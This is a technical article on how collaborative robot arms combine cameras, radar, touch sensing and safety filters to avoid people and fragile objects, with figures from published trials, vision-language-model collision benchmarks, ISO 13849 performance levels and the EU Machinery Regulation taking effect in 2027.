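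Nagao and Machida compared similar rules by average precision, using four detectors. Keeping objects that at least two detectors found scored 0.609, keeping everything that any detector found scored 0.588, and keeping only objects that all four found scored 0.493. For a robot near people, keeping everything may still be the better choice, because average precision doesn't reflect how much worse it is to miss a worker than to stop for a shadow.

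In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tested two cautious rules on a real robot cell. A KUKA KR16 arm moved returned parcels to a table where a worker inspected them. Five stereo cameras filmed the worker, and three networks of different designs estimated the positions of 13 points on the worker's body, mostly joints. The networks failed to place 0.6%, 0.8% and 2.1% of the points within 50 cm of their true positions.

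One rule stopped the arm whenever the three networks found different numbers of people or disagreed too much about where a joint was, which happened in 21% of the images. The other rule kept every joint position that any network proposed and made the arm avoid them all. It did not stop the arm for disagreement, but about 12% of the proposed joints were more than 50 cm from the real ones, so the arm had to avoid a lot of empty space. A margin of 45 cm around the estimates covered every real joint in the test under the first rule, while 30 cm was enough under the second.

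Bermuth and colleagues describe this as 100% reliability over a short test. The test had 1,100 labelled images, many of them consecutive, of only ten people, so it can't support a claim of a very low miss rate. The labels also came from the same camera images that the networks used, so they are not an independent reference.

Running several networks takes time too. The slowest handled 6.2 sets of images a second on a high-end graphics card, or one every 0.16 s. A person walks 26 cm in that time. The researchers place their system in the lowest structural category of ISO 13849 because the three results merge into one channel and the distance check has no backup. A fault in that check could make all three networks ineffective.

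### When a network outvotes a correct sensor

Many maps combine evidence as probabilities instead of counting votes. This works well if the probabilities are right and the errors are independent, but an overconfident network can erase an object from the map even when a sensor has measured it correctly.

Suppose a depth sensor registers a cable in a map cell that has no earlier readings, and the hit multiplies the odds of occupancy by 7/3, as in the earlier examples. A network then gives the cell a 95% chance of being free, which multiplies the odds by 1/19. The odds of occupancy are now 0.12, a probability of 11%, so the map marks the cell as free.

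If the network repeats its error, more images lower the estimated probability that the cable is there. After three images it is down to 0.2%, although the sensor has registered the cable every time. If the software counted the network's repeated error only once, four sensor detections would raise the probability to 61%.

A similar problem can arise when software reconciles two depth images. Dorer, Büchner and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorD*, combine a sensor's raw distances with relative depth from Depth Anything 3, a monocular network. Their software divides the image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and looks for a scale and an offset for each patch. It adjusts these, along with the distance at every pixel, to minimise a total cost with three parts:

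- deviation from the network's rescaled distances, with a weight of 2.5
- deviation from the sensor's distances, with a weight of 0.5
- deviation from the network's slopes between neighbouring pixels, with a weight of 1

After smoothing the scales and offsets across the image, the software calculates the final distance at each pixel as D = s × D_network + b, where s is the scale and b the offset. The sensor therefore influences where the surfaces lie, but their detailed shape comes from the network.

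This helps on glass. Dorer and colleagues tested the method on 398 images of difficult objects, using matt spray and three cameras to measure the true distances. The average error on the objects was 2.6 cm, compared with 3.4 cm when a single scale and offset were applied to the whole image, and 8.8 cm for a version of the network that estimates distances in metres directly. On a second collection of transparent objects, the error averaged between 7.5 and 11.2 cm, depending on the type of scene.

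The formula also implies a weakness with thin objects. A cable two pixels wide fills 3% of a patch, so the wall behind it largely determines the scale and offset. If the network has merged the cable with the wall, no single scale and offset can separate them, even if the sensor measured the cable perfectly. Doubling the sensor's weight gave slightly better results over the whole image, but the researchers kept the lower weight to limit the effect of wrong readings on transparent objects.

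A safer way to use such a method is to keep the raw readings and plan around whichever surface is nearer. The map then keeps a glass jar that the network places correctly when the sensor measures the wall behind it, as well as a cable that the sensor measures but the network omits. It also keeps phantom obstacles from both sources, so the arm takes more detours.

### How to check one sensor against another

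A cross-sensor check compares two sensors' readings of the same space and triggers a predefined response when they conflict. For example, the two sensors could be a stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera that observe a workbench from different sides.

1. The software converts both sets of measurements to the same coordinates. A calibration error of 1 degree again shifts objects 1.5 m away by about 2.6 cm.
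2. It matches measurements taken at the same moment. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 3.2 cm in 20 milliseconds, so images taken that far apart show it in two places. In the KoARob cell, the cameras were not synchronised, and Bermuth and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy.
3. It limits the comparison to places that both cameras can observe. Where a fixture blocks one view, only one camera provides evidence, and where it blocks both, the space is unknown.
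4. It applies a tolerance. If each camera has a depth error of up to 1 cm, adding the errors from calibration and timing gives a tolerance of 7.8 cm for moving objects.
5. It applies the rule for disagreement. If one camera reports a surface and the other reports free space, the map marks the place as occupied. If a large part of the image disagrees in the same direction, the software also reports a likely calibration fault.

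The check can't detect errors smaller than the tolerance. Suppose a hand 3 cm thick lies flat on the bench, and one camera measures the hand while the other measures the bench. The readings differ by less than the 7.8 cm tolerance, so the software treats them as agreeing. A larger tolerance reduces false stops but hides more real errors. Synchronised cameras and better calibration allow a smaller one.

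The comparison also needs a rule for missing data. Dorer and colleagues mapped the disagreement between the raw sensor readings and the network, and most of it was on transparent objects. The map is a useful warning, but their method sets the sensor's cost to zero wherever the sensor returned nothing. A blank pixel therefore adds no disagreement, even though nothing has confirmed the network's distance estimate there. The software should flag these pixels separately.

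When two sensors both report that a place is empty, the evidence is weaker than when both report an object there. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of objects and falsely reports an object in 1% of empty places. If their errors are independent, two reports of an object multiply the odds that one is there by 90 × 90, or 8,100. Two reports of empty space multiply the odds that the place is empty by only 9.9 × 9.9, or about 98.

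A shared blind spot weakens the second result much further. If neither sensor can detect 5% of the objects, such as those made of glass, two reports of free space multiply the odds that the space is free by about 19 instead of 98. More sensors of the same kind cannot raise that figure above 20. Where the engineer expects glass, free-space reports from two optical sensors provide almost no evidence.

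### Paired imagers and hidden space

FreeMove, a commercial system from Veo Robotics, uses time-of-flight sensors placed around the edge of the cell. Each sensor contains two imagers that observe the same scene, so the system can cross-check their readings pixel by pixel, as the company's chief technology officer, Clara Vu, describes in The Robot Report.

This comparison can reveal a damaged pixel or a failing imager, but not an error that affects both imagers equally, such as a lack of returning light from dark jeans. FreeMove handles that case in its map by counting space as empty only if it detects something behind that space. If a space gives no return and hides what lies behind it, the system classes it as unknown and treats it as occupied. It does the same for places that the robot arm or a workpiece hides from every sensor.

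The system also doesn't depend on a network to recognise people. It treats any object large enough to contain a human as a person, unless engineers labelled it as a workpiece when they set up the cell. If a worker's arm reaches out from behind a fixture, the visible part may be too small to be treated as a person, but the robot is already barred from the hidden space around it.

If a sensor detects something behind a spot, that is good evidence that no person is in the spot, because people are opaque, but the spot could still contain glass. Treating hidden space as occupied is also a drawback in large or crowded cells. An arm carrying a wide panel hides a new region whenever it moves, and if that region is close to the arm, the system has to stop it. Vu gives no figures for misses or false stops, and as the company's technology chief she has an interest in the product. Bermuth and colleagues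 list FreeMove as safety-certified, but note that depth-only systems can't distinguish a hand from a head, so they can't allow contact with a hand while preventing contact with a head.

### Radar as the second channel

Radar complements a camera well because dark clothing and poor light don't affect it. With a camera above a robot cell and a radar beside the cell, the radar can detect a worker in black reaching towards the arm even if the camera misses them. If the worker then keeps still and the radar's software filters out their echo, the camera may still detect their face or hands. Neither sensor can detect a worker behind a steel cabinet, so the system has to treat that space as occupied unless a third sensor covers it.

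Schmidt and colleagues built a pair of radars for a ceiling-mounted X-ray robot, where an exposed camera would be hard to keep clean. One radar sends a continuous wave with a changing frequency, and the other sends pulses. Both work at about 60 GHz behind the same plastic cover. During set-up, the software records the echoes from the cover and the surrounding equipment, then later looks for deviations from that pattern. The robot slows down when something comes near it and stops when something enters the inner zone.

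In the tests, a person repeatedly approached the moving robot, and it slowed or stopped each time. The researchers also smeared a cover with water, disinfectant and pig's blood, and both radars still detected a human arm and a chair. The pulsed radar penetrated the cover and the blood better. The researchers do not report the number of trials or a miss rate. They ran the safety logic in ordinary software because they had not yet built the full safety hardware.

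The two radars process echoes differently, which protects against some faults, but they share the same cover, frequency band and method of subtracting the background. If a metal trolley stands in front of both during set-up, its echo becomes part of the background, and anyone behind it may be hidden from both.

Commercial claims for radar go much further. Algorized (2026) announced a system on a KUKA arm that it says can detect breathing and heartbeat, predict people's intentions and work through obstructions with "zero latency". No sensor system has zero latency, and the announcement includes no test results. According to the announcement, the Texas Instruments radar sensor has a safety certification, but the certification does not cover Algorized's neural network, which interprets the signal.

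According to Texas Instruments (2025), the technical specification IEC TS 61496-5 lists tests for radar devices that protect people, including detection, response time, position accuracy and interference from objects inside and outside the zone. Those tests cover the radar alone. A buyer who wants to know how much the radar adds to a camera also needs trials that measure how often the radar misses a person the camera has already missed.

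## Checking the path before and during motion

A second sensor can correct the map, but the robot must still decide whether the evidence for a particular movement is good enough. Software can do this by running checks in a fixed order before the arm starts. It must then keep checking while the arm moves, because people and objects can enter the path.

### The check before the arm starts

1. The software computes the swept volume of the planned movement, including the gripper, the load and the distance the arm needs to stop.
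2. It looks up every map cell in that volume. A cell passes only if a sensor has recently measured it as free. Unknown cells fail, and so do cells that appear free only because a network filled in a distance.
3. It widens the volume by the calibrated margin and checks the added cells in the same way.
4. It compares the result with a second source, such as radar, ultrasound or an object detector that works on the colour image.
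5. It chooses a response, from going ahead to stopping.

A forearm and gripper 12 cm thick sweep through about 5.7 litres of space, or 700 2-cm cells, when they reach 50 cm into a shelf. Adding a 3 cm margin on every side raises that to about 12.7 litres, or 1,600 cells, so even a small margin more than doubles the space the sensors have to cover.

The maximum safe age of a reading depends on what could have moved since it was taken. On a shelf that nobody can reach, a minute-old reading may be fine. Near people, the limit is the time a hand would take to get from the nearest unobserved place to the path. If the camera saw 50 cm of empty space around the path and then lost its view, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could enter the path 0.31 seconds later. The robot's reach takes two seconds at 0.25 m/s, so a single check at the start isn't enough.

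| What the check finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Every cell recently measured as free, and the sources agree | Go |
| The path is free, but a person is near or a detection is doubtful | Slow down |
| Some cells are hidden or the sources disagree, and another view is possible | Look from another angle |
| No camera can see the place, and anything likely to be there tolerates light contact | Feel the way |
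| The robot can't settle the question, but a person can inspect the place | Ask |
| A person may be in the path, or no other response works | Stop, or don't start |

Slowing down gives the sensors more time and makes contact gentler, but the robot can still hit an object its sensors can't detect. For example, an arm moving at 5 cm/s can push a glass off a bench.

### Reaching past a glass beaker

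A laboratory robot arm has to fetch a bottle from a bench. An empty glass beaker, 10 cm wide, stands 60 cm from the camera on the arm's wrist, and the wall behind it is 85 cm from the camera. The depth camera measures the distance to the wall through the glass, so the map marks the beaker's position as free and the planner plans a path that takes the forearm through it.

The first three steps don't catch the error because the swept volume is correct, its cells hold recent free-space readings from a real sensor, and the margin only adds more cells that look free.

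Catching the error then depends on the second source. Another depth camera would probably make the same mistake, but a detector that works on the colour image may find the beaker by its rim and the distorted background. The detector gives the beaker's direction but not a reliable distance, so the software has to treat every cell inside the outline, from the camera to the wall, as unknown. The planned path now fails the check.

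The arm can resolve this by moving the camera to another angle. If the camera moves 20 cm sideways, the middle of the beaker shifts by 233 pixels in the image (700 × 0.2 / 0.6), while a mark on the wall shifts by 165. From the beaker's shift, the software can calculate that it is 60 cm away without any depth reading from the glass. An error of 10 pixels in the outline would change the calculated distance by about 3 cm. The software blocks the region where the two outlines overlap when projected into space, adds the margin, plans a new path and repeats the check from the first step.

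If the detector misses the beaker too, the path passes every check and the arm hits it. But the engineer knows that people leave glassware on this bench, so a rule can require an ultrasonic reading or a technician's confirmation before the arm moves within 20 cm of the surface, regardless of the camera data. Detecting obstacles by touch is a poor option here because the beaker, like the wine glass earlier, would tip over long before the arm's joints registered the contact.

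### What a safety filter proves

Some robots pass every command through a safety filter, software that changes a command as little as necessary to keep the robot within set limits. A common design uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle and α is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, but only 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. Because this limit shrinks in proportion to the distance, the arm provably won't hit the obstacle if the robot follows its commands accurately.

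The proof covers only obstacles in the map. In the beaker example, the nearest mapped surface is the wall, 25 cm behind the front of the glass. When the arm reaches the glass, h is still 25 cm, so the filter would allow 50 cm/s. The arm breaks the beaker, and the log shows no violation.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on a Franka arm. They mapped each scene from about 50 to 200 depth images, fitted smooth shapes to the points on each object, and ran the filter 45 times a second. A person steered the arm through 40 movements for each method. The arm broke a limit in 11–70% of time steps without a filter, depending on the scene and the object it held, and in none with the full filter.

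The limits used in that count came from the same point clouds as the filter's limits, so a count of zero doesn't show whether the cameras missed an object. The scenes were also static, apart from what the robot moved. To test perception and the filter together, an engineer has to count real contacts or compare the arm's path with object positions from an independent source.

Unlike a depth map, the filter includes rules about which movements would be unwise with a given object, such as carrying a cup of water above a laptop. Brunke and colleagues got these rules by asking a language model, GPT-4o. On a test set of more than 50 such rules, the better prompting method found 99% of them, though only 60% of the rules it proposed were right. Wrong rules mostly limit where the robot can move, but if a laptop is missing from the map, the filter has no rule for it.

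A filter can also be added to vision-language-action models that have no explicit mechanism for avoiding obstacles. *VLSA* (2025) describes a safety layer that corrects a model's movements without retraining it, and reports a 59.16% improvement in obstacle avoidance on the researchers' own benchmark. The layer's "theoretical guarantees" still depend on the accuracy of the obstacle positions it receives.

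### When a verdict goes out of date

Some sources are too slow to update the map with every image. A vision-language model might need half a second or more to decide whether the object on the path is a box or a hand, and one may have replaced the other by the time the robot uses the answer. Trusting the latest answer until the next one arrives is therefore risky. The robot could always assume the object is a person, but then it may never get past a box.

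A compromise is to let the margin grow as the answer ages:

p(t) = c + (p₀ − c)e^(−t/T)

r(t) = r₀ + D·p(t)

Here p is the assumed probability that the object is a person, p₀ is its value just after the model answers, and c is a cautious value for when nothing is known. T sets how quickly p moves from p₀ to c, r₀ is the margin for an ordinary object, and D is the extra distance for a person. Suppose c = 0.7, T = 1 second, r₀ = 3 cm and D = 10 cm. If the model has just identified the object as a box and p₀ is 0.1, the margin is 4 cm. It grows to 6.4 cm after half a second and 7.8 cm after one second, and levels off at 10 cm.

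After the model reports a person, p starts above c and falls towards it, so the formula shrinks the margin even though nobody has seen the person leave. A safer version would only let the margin grow as the report ages. The margin also grows far too slowly to account for a moving hand, which covers 6 cm in 0.04 seconds. The ageing margin covers uncertainty about what is standing there, and a faster sensor has to handle movement.

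In 2026, researchers compared the three rules on a small Niryo arm that had to carry an object past a box. When the rule was to always assume a person, the arm never moved while the box was there. When the rule was to rely on the latest answer, the arm delivered the object in all six runs, but in one of them the tool entered the box's outline as the camera had measured it. With the ageing margin, the tool stayed outside the outline in all three runs. The arm delivered the object in two of them and stopped in the other because the box was too close to the destination.

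These runs provide little evidence of how much it helps to age the margin. The tool entered the outline because the detector had lost the box for four control cycles, and similar losses occurred in every run. The ageing rule also had a fixed extra margin of 12 mm that the other two rules lacked. In a simpler simulation without the extra margin, the ageing rule was significantly safer than trusting the latest answer, but the difference disappeared when both rules had the extra margin.

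The researchers also found that they had started their clock when the model answered rather than when the camera took the image. This understated the age of the evidence, so the margin was slightly too small after the model reported a box. Such a system should record the time of the image.

### Touch as a probe

A robot arm may have no useful camera view inside a cabinet or an engine bay. If nothing there is fragile and nobody can reach in, the arm can move slowly and locate obstacles by touch.

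Saund and Berenson, in *Motion Planning for Manipulators in Unknown Environments with Contact Sensing Uncertainty*, detected contact without a touch-sensitive skin. Their software calculates the torque each joint should need and subtracts it from the measured torque. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the arm has touched something. A push on the forearm loads the joints between it and the base, so the outermost joint with excess torque shows which parts of the arm may be in contact.

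This still leaves hundreds of cells where the obstacle could be. The software groups them into a set in which at least one cell must be occupied, and removes any cell the arm has already passed through. It estimates the risk of a new path as the share of the set that the path would cross. If a new path crosses 20 of the 200 cells left by one contact, its risk is 10%. If it also crosses 30 of the 100 cells left by a second contact, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. A path that has just failed crosses its whole set, so its risk is 100% and the arm doesn't try it again.

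The usual alternative adds up all the suspected obstacle locations in one map. Near a narrow opening, a few contacts with the frame can then raise the planner's penalty for going through the opening. In trials with narrow openings, the single-map method reached the goal about 40–60% of the time. The method that keeps separate sets reached it every time and was roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

In one respect, moving the arm through a space is better evidence that the space is free than a camera's reading, because the arm can't pass through glass without touching it. But a paper cup or a loose cable may give way without pushing any joint over its contact-detection threshold. The map then marks the space as free, which is correct only because the arm has moved the object out of it. Saund and Berenson limit their method to places where contact doesn't damage the robot. Near people and breakable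 objects, contact must also not harm whatever the arm might touch.

### A learned monitor on a factory floor

Once a robot is moving, the system has to check whether anything is entering its path. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used a neural network for this check on a working production line. A two-armed robot at a Neuromeka factory in Pohang, South Korea, inserted and soldered motor cables without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and finished 108 motors.

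A laser scanner at the corner of the workstation measures the surroundings in three dimensions, and the network predicts which cells contain something that doesn't belong to the station. The stop zone covers the active workspace, and a slow-down zone around it extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the stop zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the slow-down zone exceeds that threshold. It resumes by itself when the zones are clear.

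The 0.1% threshold prevents a few stray points from stopping the robot, but it also sets how large an intruder must be to stop it. If a stop zone measures 1.5 by 1 by 1 m, 0.1% of it is 1.5 litres. A hand is about 0.4 litres, so it might not trigger the stop alone, but a hand with most of an arm would. A fixed number of neighbouring cells would be a better trigger because it wouldn't grow with the zone.

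The zones also leave little time to react. A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses a 0.3 m zone in 0.19 seconds. The example arm needs a protective separation distance of 1.09 m, and slowing to 70% speed would reduce that only to about 0.84 m. Kim and colleagues set the reduced speed to stay within conservative limits for contact, which is a reasonable defence for the arm with the gripper. That defence is weaker for the arm holding a soldering iron, which can burn someone at any speed.

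Workers came to load or unload material about every 12 to 15 minutes, so the run included perhaps 20 to 25 visits. Even if the monitor reacted correctly every time, its true miss rate could still be one visit in nine. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and say certification would require more rigorous validation.

### Low confidence as a reason to slow down

A detector's confidence score can also trigger a response. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring RAS operation*, give guidance for monitoring a robot cell with an overhead camera and a network that detects the robot and the operator. As an example, they set a confidence threshold of 80% and discard any detection below it.

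Slowing the arm in response to a doubtful detection is safer for people, as with the two thresholds described earlier. The software could also treat the place as occupied until several clear views show that it is empty. According to the guidance, continuous video makes up for misses in single images, but this works only if the score recovers quickly.

Wang and colleagues account for uncertainty about position more carefully. They repeated the camera calibration five times, found a spread of 5 cm, and widened the boxes around the operator and the robot by 5, 10 or 15 cm, depending on how certain they wanted to be. Their warning starts when the two boxes overlap, so even with 15 cm added to each box, it starts at a gap of 30 cm, far less than the example arm needs to stop for someone walking towards it. According to the guidance, the method is not certified and shouldn't be the only safety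 system.

### Can a vision-language model keep watch?

A vision-language model could in principle detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* tests whether current models can recognise a collision at all. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, has 2,940 simulated episodes of a Spot robot in a home with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgement.

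Each model received short clips, with images from three moments. In one task, the model had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it had to warn of a collision before contact. Each task had 450 clips, 150 for each of the three answers. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the robot and the person were less than 1.5 m apart but didn't touch.

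The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. Random guessing would score about 33%. The table gives the results with colour images from all four cameras.

| | Current state, Macro-F1 | Contact with surroundings, F1 | Early warning, Macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
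|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 43.1% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 46.4% | 48.9% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 34% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 22% |

No other input raised the best score for the current state above 56.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best early-warning score, 51.2%, with colour-coded depth images. Rewording the question improved GPT-5.5's score by only 3.3 points at most.

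The models were worst at recognising collisions with furniture and walls. Averaged over models and inputs, they recognised 21.5% of these collisions, compared with 39% of collisions with the person. In the early-warning task, about half of the errors on imminent collisions with the surroundings were warnings of a collision with the person instead. This mistake does little harm if the robot stops for any alarm, but a robot that backs away from the person may back into furniture.

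An overhead map of both paths reduced false alarms to 34%, 28% and 6% for the three models. But the models became worse at recognising existing contact, and Gemini Robotics-ER fell to 24.2%. The map also requires another system to track the person, and that system's mistakes would carry over into it.

Results were also poor on real footage. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on 50 clips of a mobile robot among walking people, with distances recorded by motion capture. Asked whether the robot was within a metre of the person, the model was right in 52% of the clips, about the same as tossing a coin. In 49 of the 50, its answer was consistent with its own distance estimates, so the estimates were at fault. In 6 of the 20 frames where the true distance was above 2 m, it estimated less than 1 m. The camera was on the person's head, which may make distances harder to judge than if it were on the robot.

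A warning can also come too late to stop the arm. The early-warning clips for collisions with a person end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The example arm needs 0.4 seconds to react and brake, so a model has at most 0.27 seconds to produce an answer, and no time in the shortest clips.

All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which took part in the RoboARC trials, so current models may well score higher. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests models as safety guards on first-person video. It measures missed dangers separately from needless interventions in routine activity that only looks alarming, whereas a single safe-or-unsafe score combines the two errors.

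Models are better at judging whether a step has worked. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 36,000 examples of robot successes and failures. The model compares images from before and after each step. On three sets of real images, it judged 77–86% of completed steps correctly. This check can stop a robot from pouring into a beaker it has just knocked over, but it happens only after the robot has hit the beaker.

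An engineer can still use a vision-language model as an extra monitor, provided that it can slow the arm but never speed it up or cancel a stop from another sensor. Even in that limited role, false alarms in 70% or more of near misses would often slow the arm unnecessarily in a busy cell.

### Robots that freeze and stops that do harm

A strict check can leave a robot unable to move. The reach into the shelf involved about 1,600 cells. If noise made each cell fail independently once in 1,000 checks, the check would reject about 80% of free paths.

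When cells fail the check, taking a second image is safer than ignoring a small share of failures. A cable that crosses the widened volume occupies about nine cells, or 0.6%, so a tolerance of 1% would let the arm run into it. With a second image, random noise would make the same cell fail twice in only about 0.2% of reaches. A cell that keeps failing probably has a lasting cause, which justifies a look from another angle.

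Safety checks slow the work less when they are quick and the robot resumes by itself. In the Neuromeka factory, the robot took 159 seconds per motor without interruptions and averaged about 172 seconds over the whole run, so safety pauses, material handling and other delays together added about 8%. In a small user study, Brunke and colleagues found that people steering a robot arm completed 132 tasks an hour with the safety filter and 120 without it. Operators may work faster if they don't have to worry about every edge.

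A robot also needs a limit on how many times it looks again before it asks someone, and that person needs a better view than the robot had. In TouchSafeBench, the human expert's F1 for contact with the surroundings was 34% with images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and 60% when two outside cameras were added. A remote operator who sees only the wrist camera's picture of the beaker may approve the same bad path, while a technician at the bench can look at the beaker directly.

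Stopping is not always safe either. An arm that halts with a soldering iron on a joint keeps heating the joint, and a humanoid that loses power can fall. An arm that stops deep inside a shelf may block its camera's view. The map cells around the arm then get no new readings, so the check never passes and the arm stays where it is.

The best way for the arm to back out is usually along the path it came in on, because it has just passed through that space and any obstacle there must have arrived since. The software still has to check for a hand behind the arm before it backs out. Before the movement starts, the software can also choose waiting points where the arm can hold its load safely and the camera has a clear view. For an arm carrying hot liquid, those points should be over a tray and away from where people walk.

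## When learned vision may be trusted with a safety function

Robot builders usually split the work between two channels. One uses cameras and neural networks to select what to pick up and plan the movement. The safety case relies only on the other, in which a laser scanner or light curtain signals a safety controller that can stop the arm whatever the planner is doing.

Whether a network belongs in the safety case depends on what happens when it fails. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If a scanner stops the arm when people are near, a network that only chooses which soup can to pick up doesn't perform a safety function. But a network does perform one if it lets the arm speed up when it detects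 nobody, even if the manufacturer sells it as a way to save time.

### What the split protects and what it leaves exposed

If the planner's camera misses a worker who walks up to the arm, the scanner still stops the arm at the usual distance. Engineers can also retrain the network without redoing the safety case, as long as the arm's speed, reach and tools stay within the limits the safety controller enforces.

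The second channel protects only people, and only where it detects them. Suppose a worker stands at a shared bench, in a zone where the arm may move slowly, and reaches for a part. A scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs, which are in a permitted position, but not the hand. Only the arm's speed and force limits then protect the hand, and they are not enough if the arm holds a blade or a soldering iron. A light curtain across the bench would detect the hand, but it would also stop the arm every time the worker reached in.

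For objects such as the glass beaker, the planner's map remains the only protection.

### What a performance level counts

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by how often a fault is likely to disable it without the robot stopping.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (about 1 year) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
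| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The required level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The standard's risk graph gives levels a to c for injuries that heal and c to e for serious ones.

Engineers calculate a safety function's performance level from its parts. Ding and colleagues list four inputs: how much redundancy the design has, how long each channel runs before a dangerous fault, what share of those faults the system detects itself, and how well it resists a single cause disabling several channels. They quote a Siemens example of an emergency stop on an ordinary machine, in which the button and its wiring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹,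 and the two contactors (switches that cut the motor power) 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one failure in 136 million hours, which easily meets level e.

These figures describe parts that break, such as a contactor that welds shut. But a network can miss a crouching worker even when the camera and the computer are working as designed, and it will probably miss the next person who crouches in the same place.

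If a network misses one encounter in 1,000 and the cell has ten encounters an hour, the network misses someone every 100 hours on average. Hardware at the limit of level d fails dangerously once in a million hours. The misses are therefore 10,000 times as frequent as the hardware failures, but they are not included in the calculation.

Reliable hardware is easily confused with reliable detection, as the design in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. It runs camera-based person detection on two inexpensive computer boards that monitor each other, and aims for performance level d. If one board freezes, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. But if both boards run the same network on similar images, they can miss the same worker while each correctly reports that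 the other is working.

The allowance for common-cause failures doesn't cover correlated errors between learned networks. Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of failures in redundant parts have a common cause, and call this conservative. In tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, the errors of networks trained on separate images still had a correlation of about 0.6.

ISO 13849-1 addresses design errors in software through rules on how engineers specify, write and test it, but it doesn't assign those errors an hourly rate. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation.

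### Why a test piece works for a scanner

Certified sensors can miss people too. A laser scanner at ankle height never detects a hand on the bench, and its performance level does not reflect that gap. The standards allow this because the designer knows in advance where the blind spot is and can guard it another way.

Safety standards also require tests of what a sensor detects, separate from how often it breaks. IEC 61496, the standard for devices such as light curtains and scanners, uses test pieces of a set size, including a very dark one for scanners that reflects only 1.8% of the light. If a scanner reliably detects that piece at 4 m, it should also detect a larger or brighter object there, because that object reflects at least as much light back to the scanner.

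No comparable rule exists for a network. A detector that finds a small person in dark clothing may miss a tall one in a white protective suit, because its output depends on how closely the image resembles its training data. A tester therefore can't pick one case as the hardest and assume that all the others are easier.

IEC 61496 includes a technical specification for cameras that watch for interruptions of a known background pattern, and another for stereo cameras. Both methods detect that something is there without having to recognise it as a person. IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers safety-related sensors in general, including combinations of sensors.

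The current standard for robots is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished cell with its tools, workpieces and safeguards. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 dates from 2023, but Ding and colleagues used the 2015 edition.

Standards bodies have only begun to write rules for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design a safety function. The split between planner and scanner is an example of the second. Nemko points out that the document, as a technical report, offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

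A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. Its first part will cover the same three uses and apply alongside the existing functional-safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. The part with worked examples, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. A manufacturer who wants to put a network inside a safety function therefore has little settled text to follow.

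### European law from January 2027

As of December 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive still governs new machines in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January because the first printed version of the regulation contained miscalculated dates, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive stay valid until they expire.

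The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most vision networks stop learning before they leave the factory. The test company Intertek (2025) argues that these networks still count as self-evolving because they evolved during training and the effects appear in use. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, also takes this broad reading and says that any machine learning in a safety function will need outside certification. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the broad reading. The narrow reading, which covers only systems that keep learning in use, has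 some support in the Regulation's text, which mentions a "learning phase" and hazards from a machine's "intended evolution".

Devices that detect people are also on a second list, and Gowling WLG explains that products on that list need outside assessment unless the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards (standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet its rules). A person detector sold as a separate product therefore needs an assessor on either reading, as long as no such standard covers learned detection. But if a robot maker builds the network into its own arm, the arm might be on neither list under the narrow reading, and the maker could then declare it compliant without an assessor.

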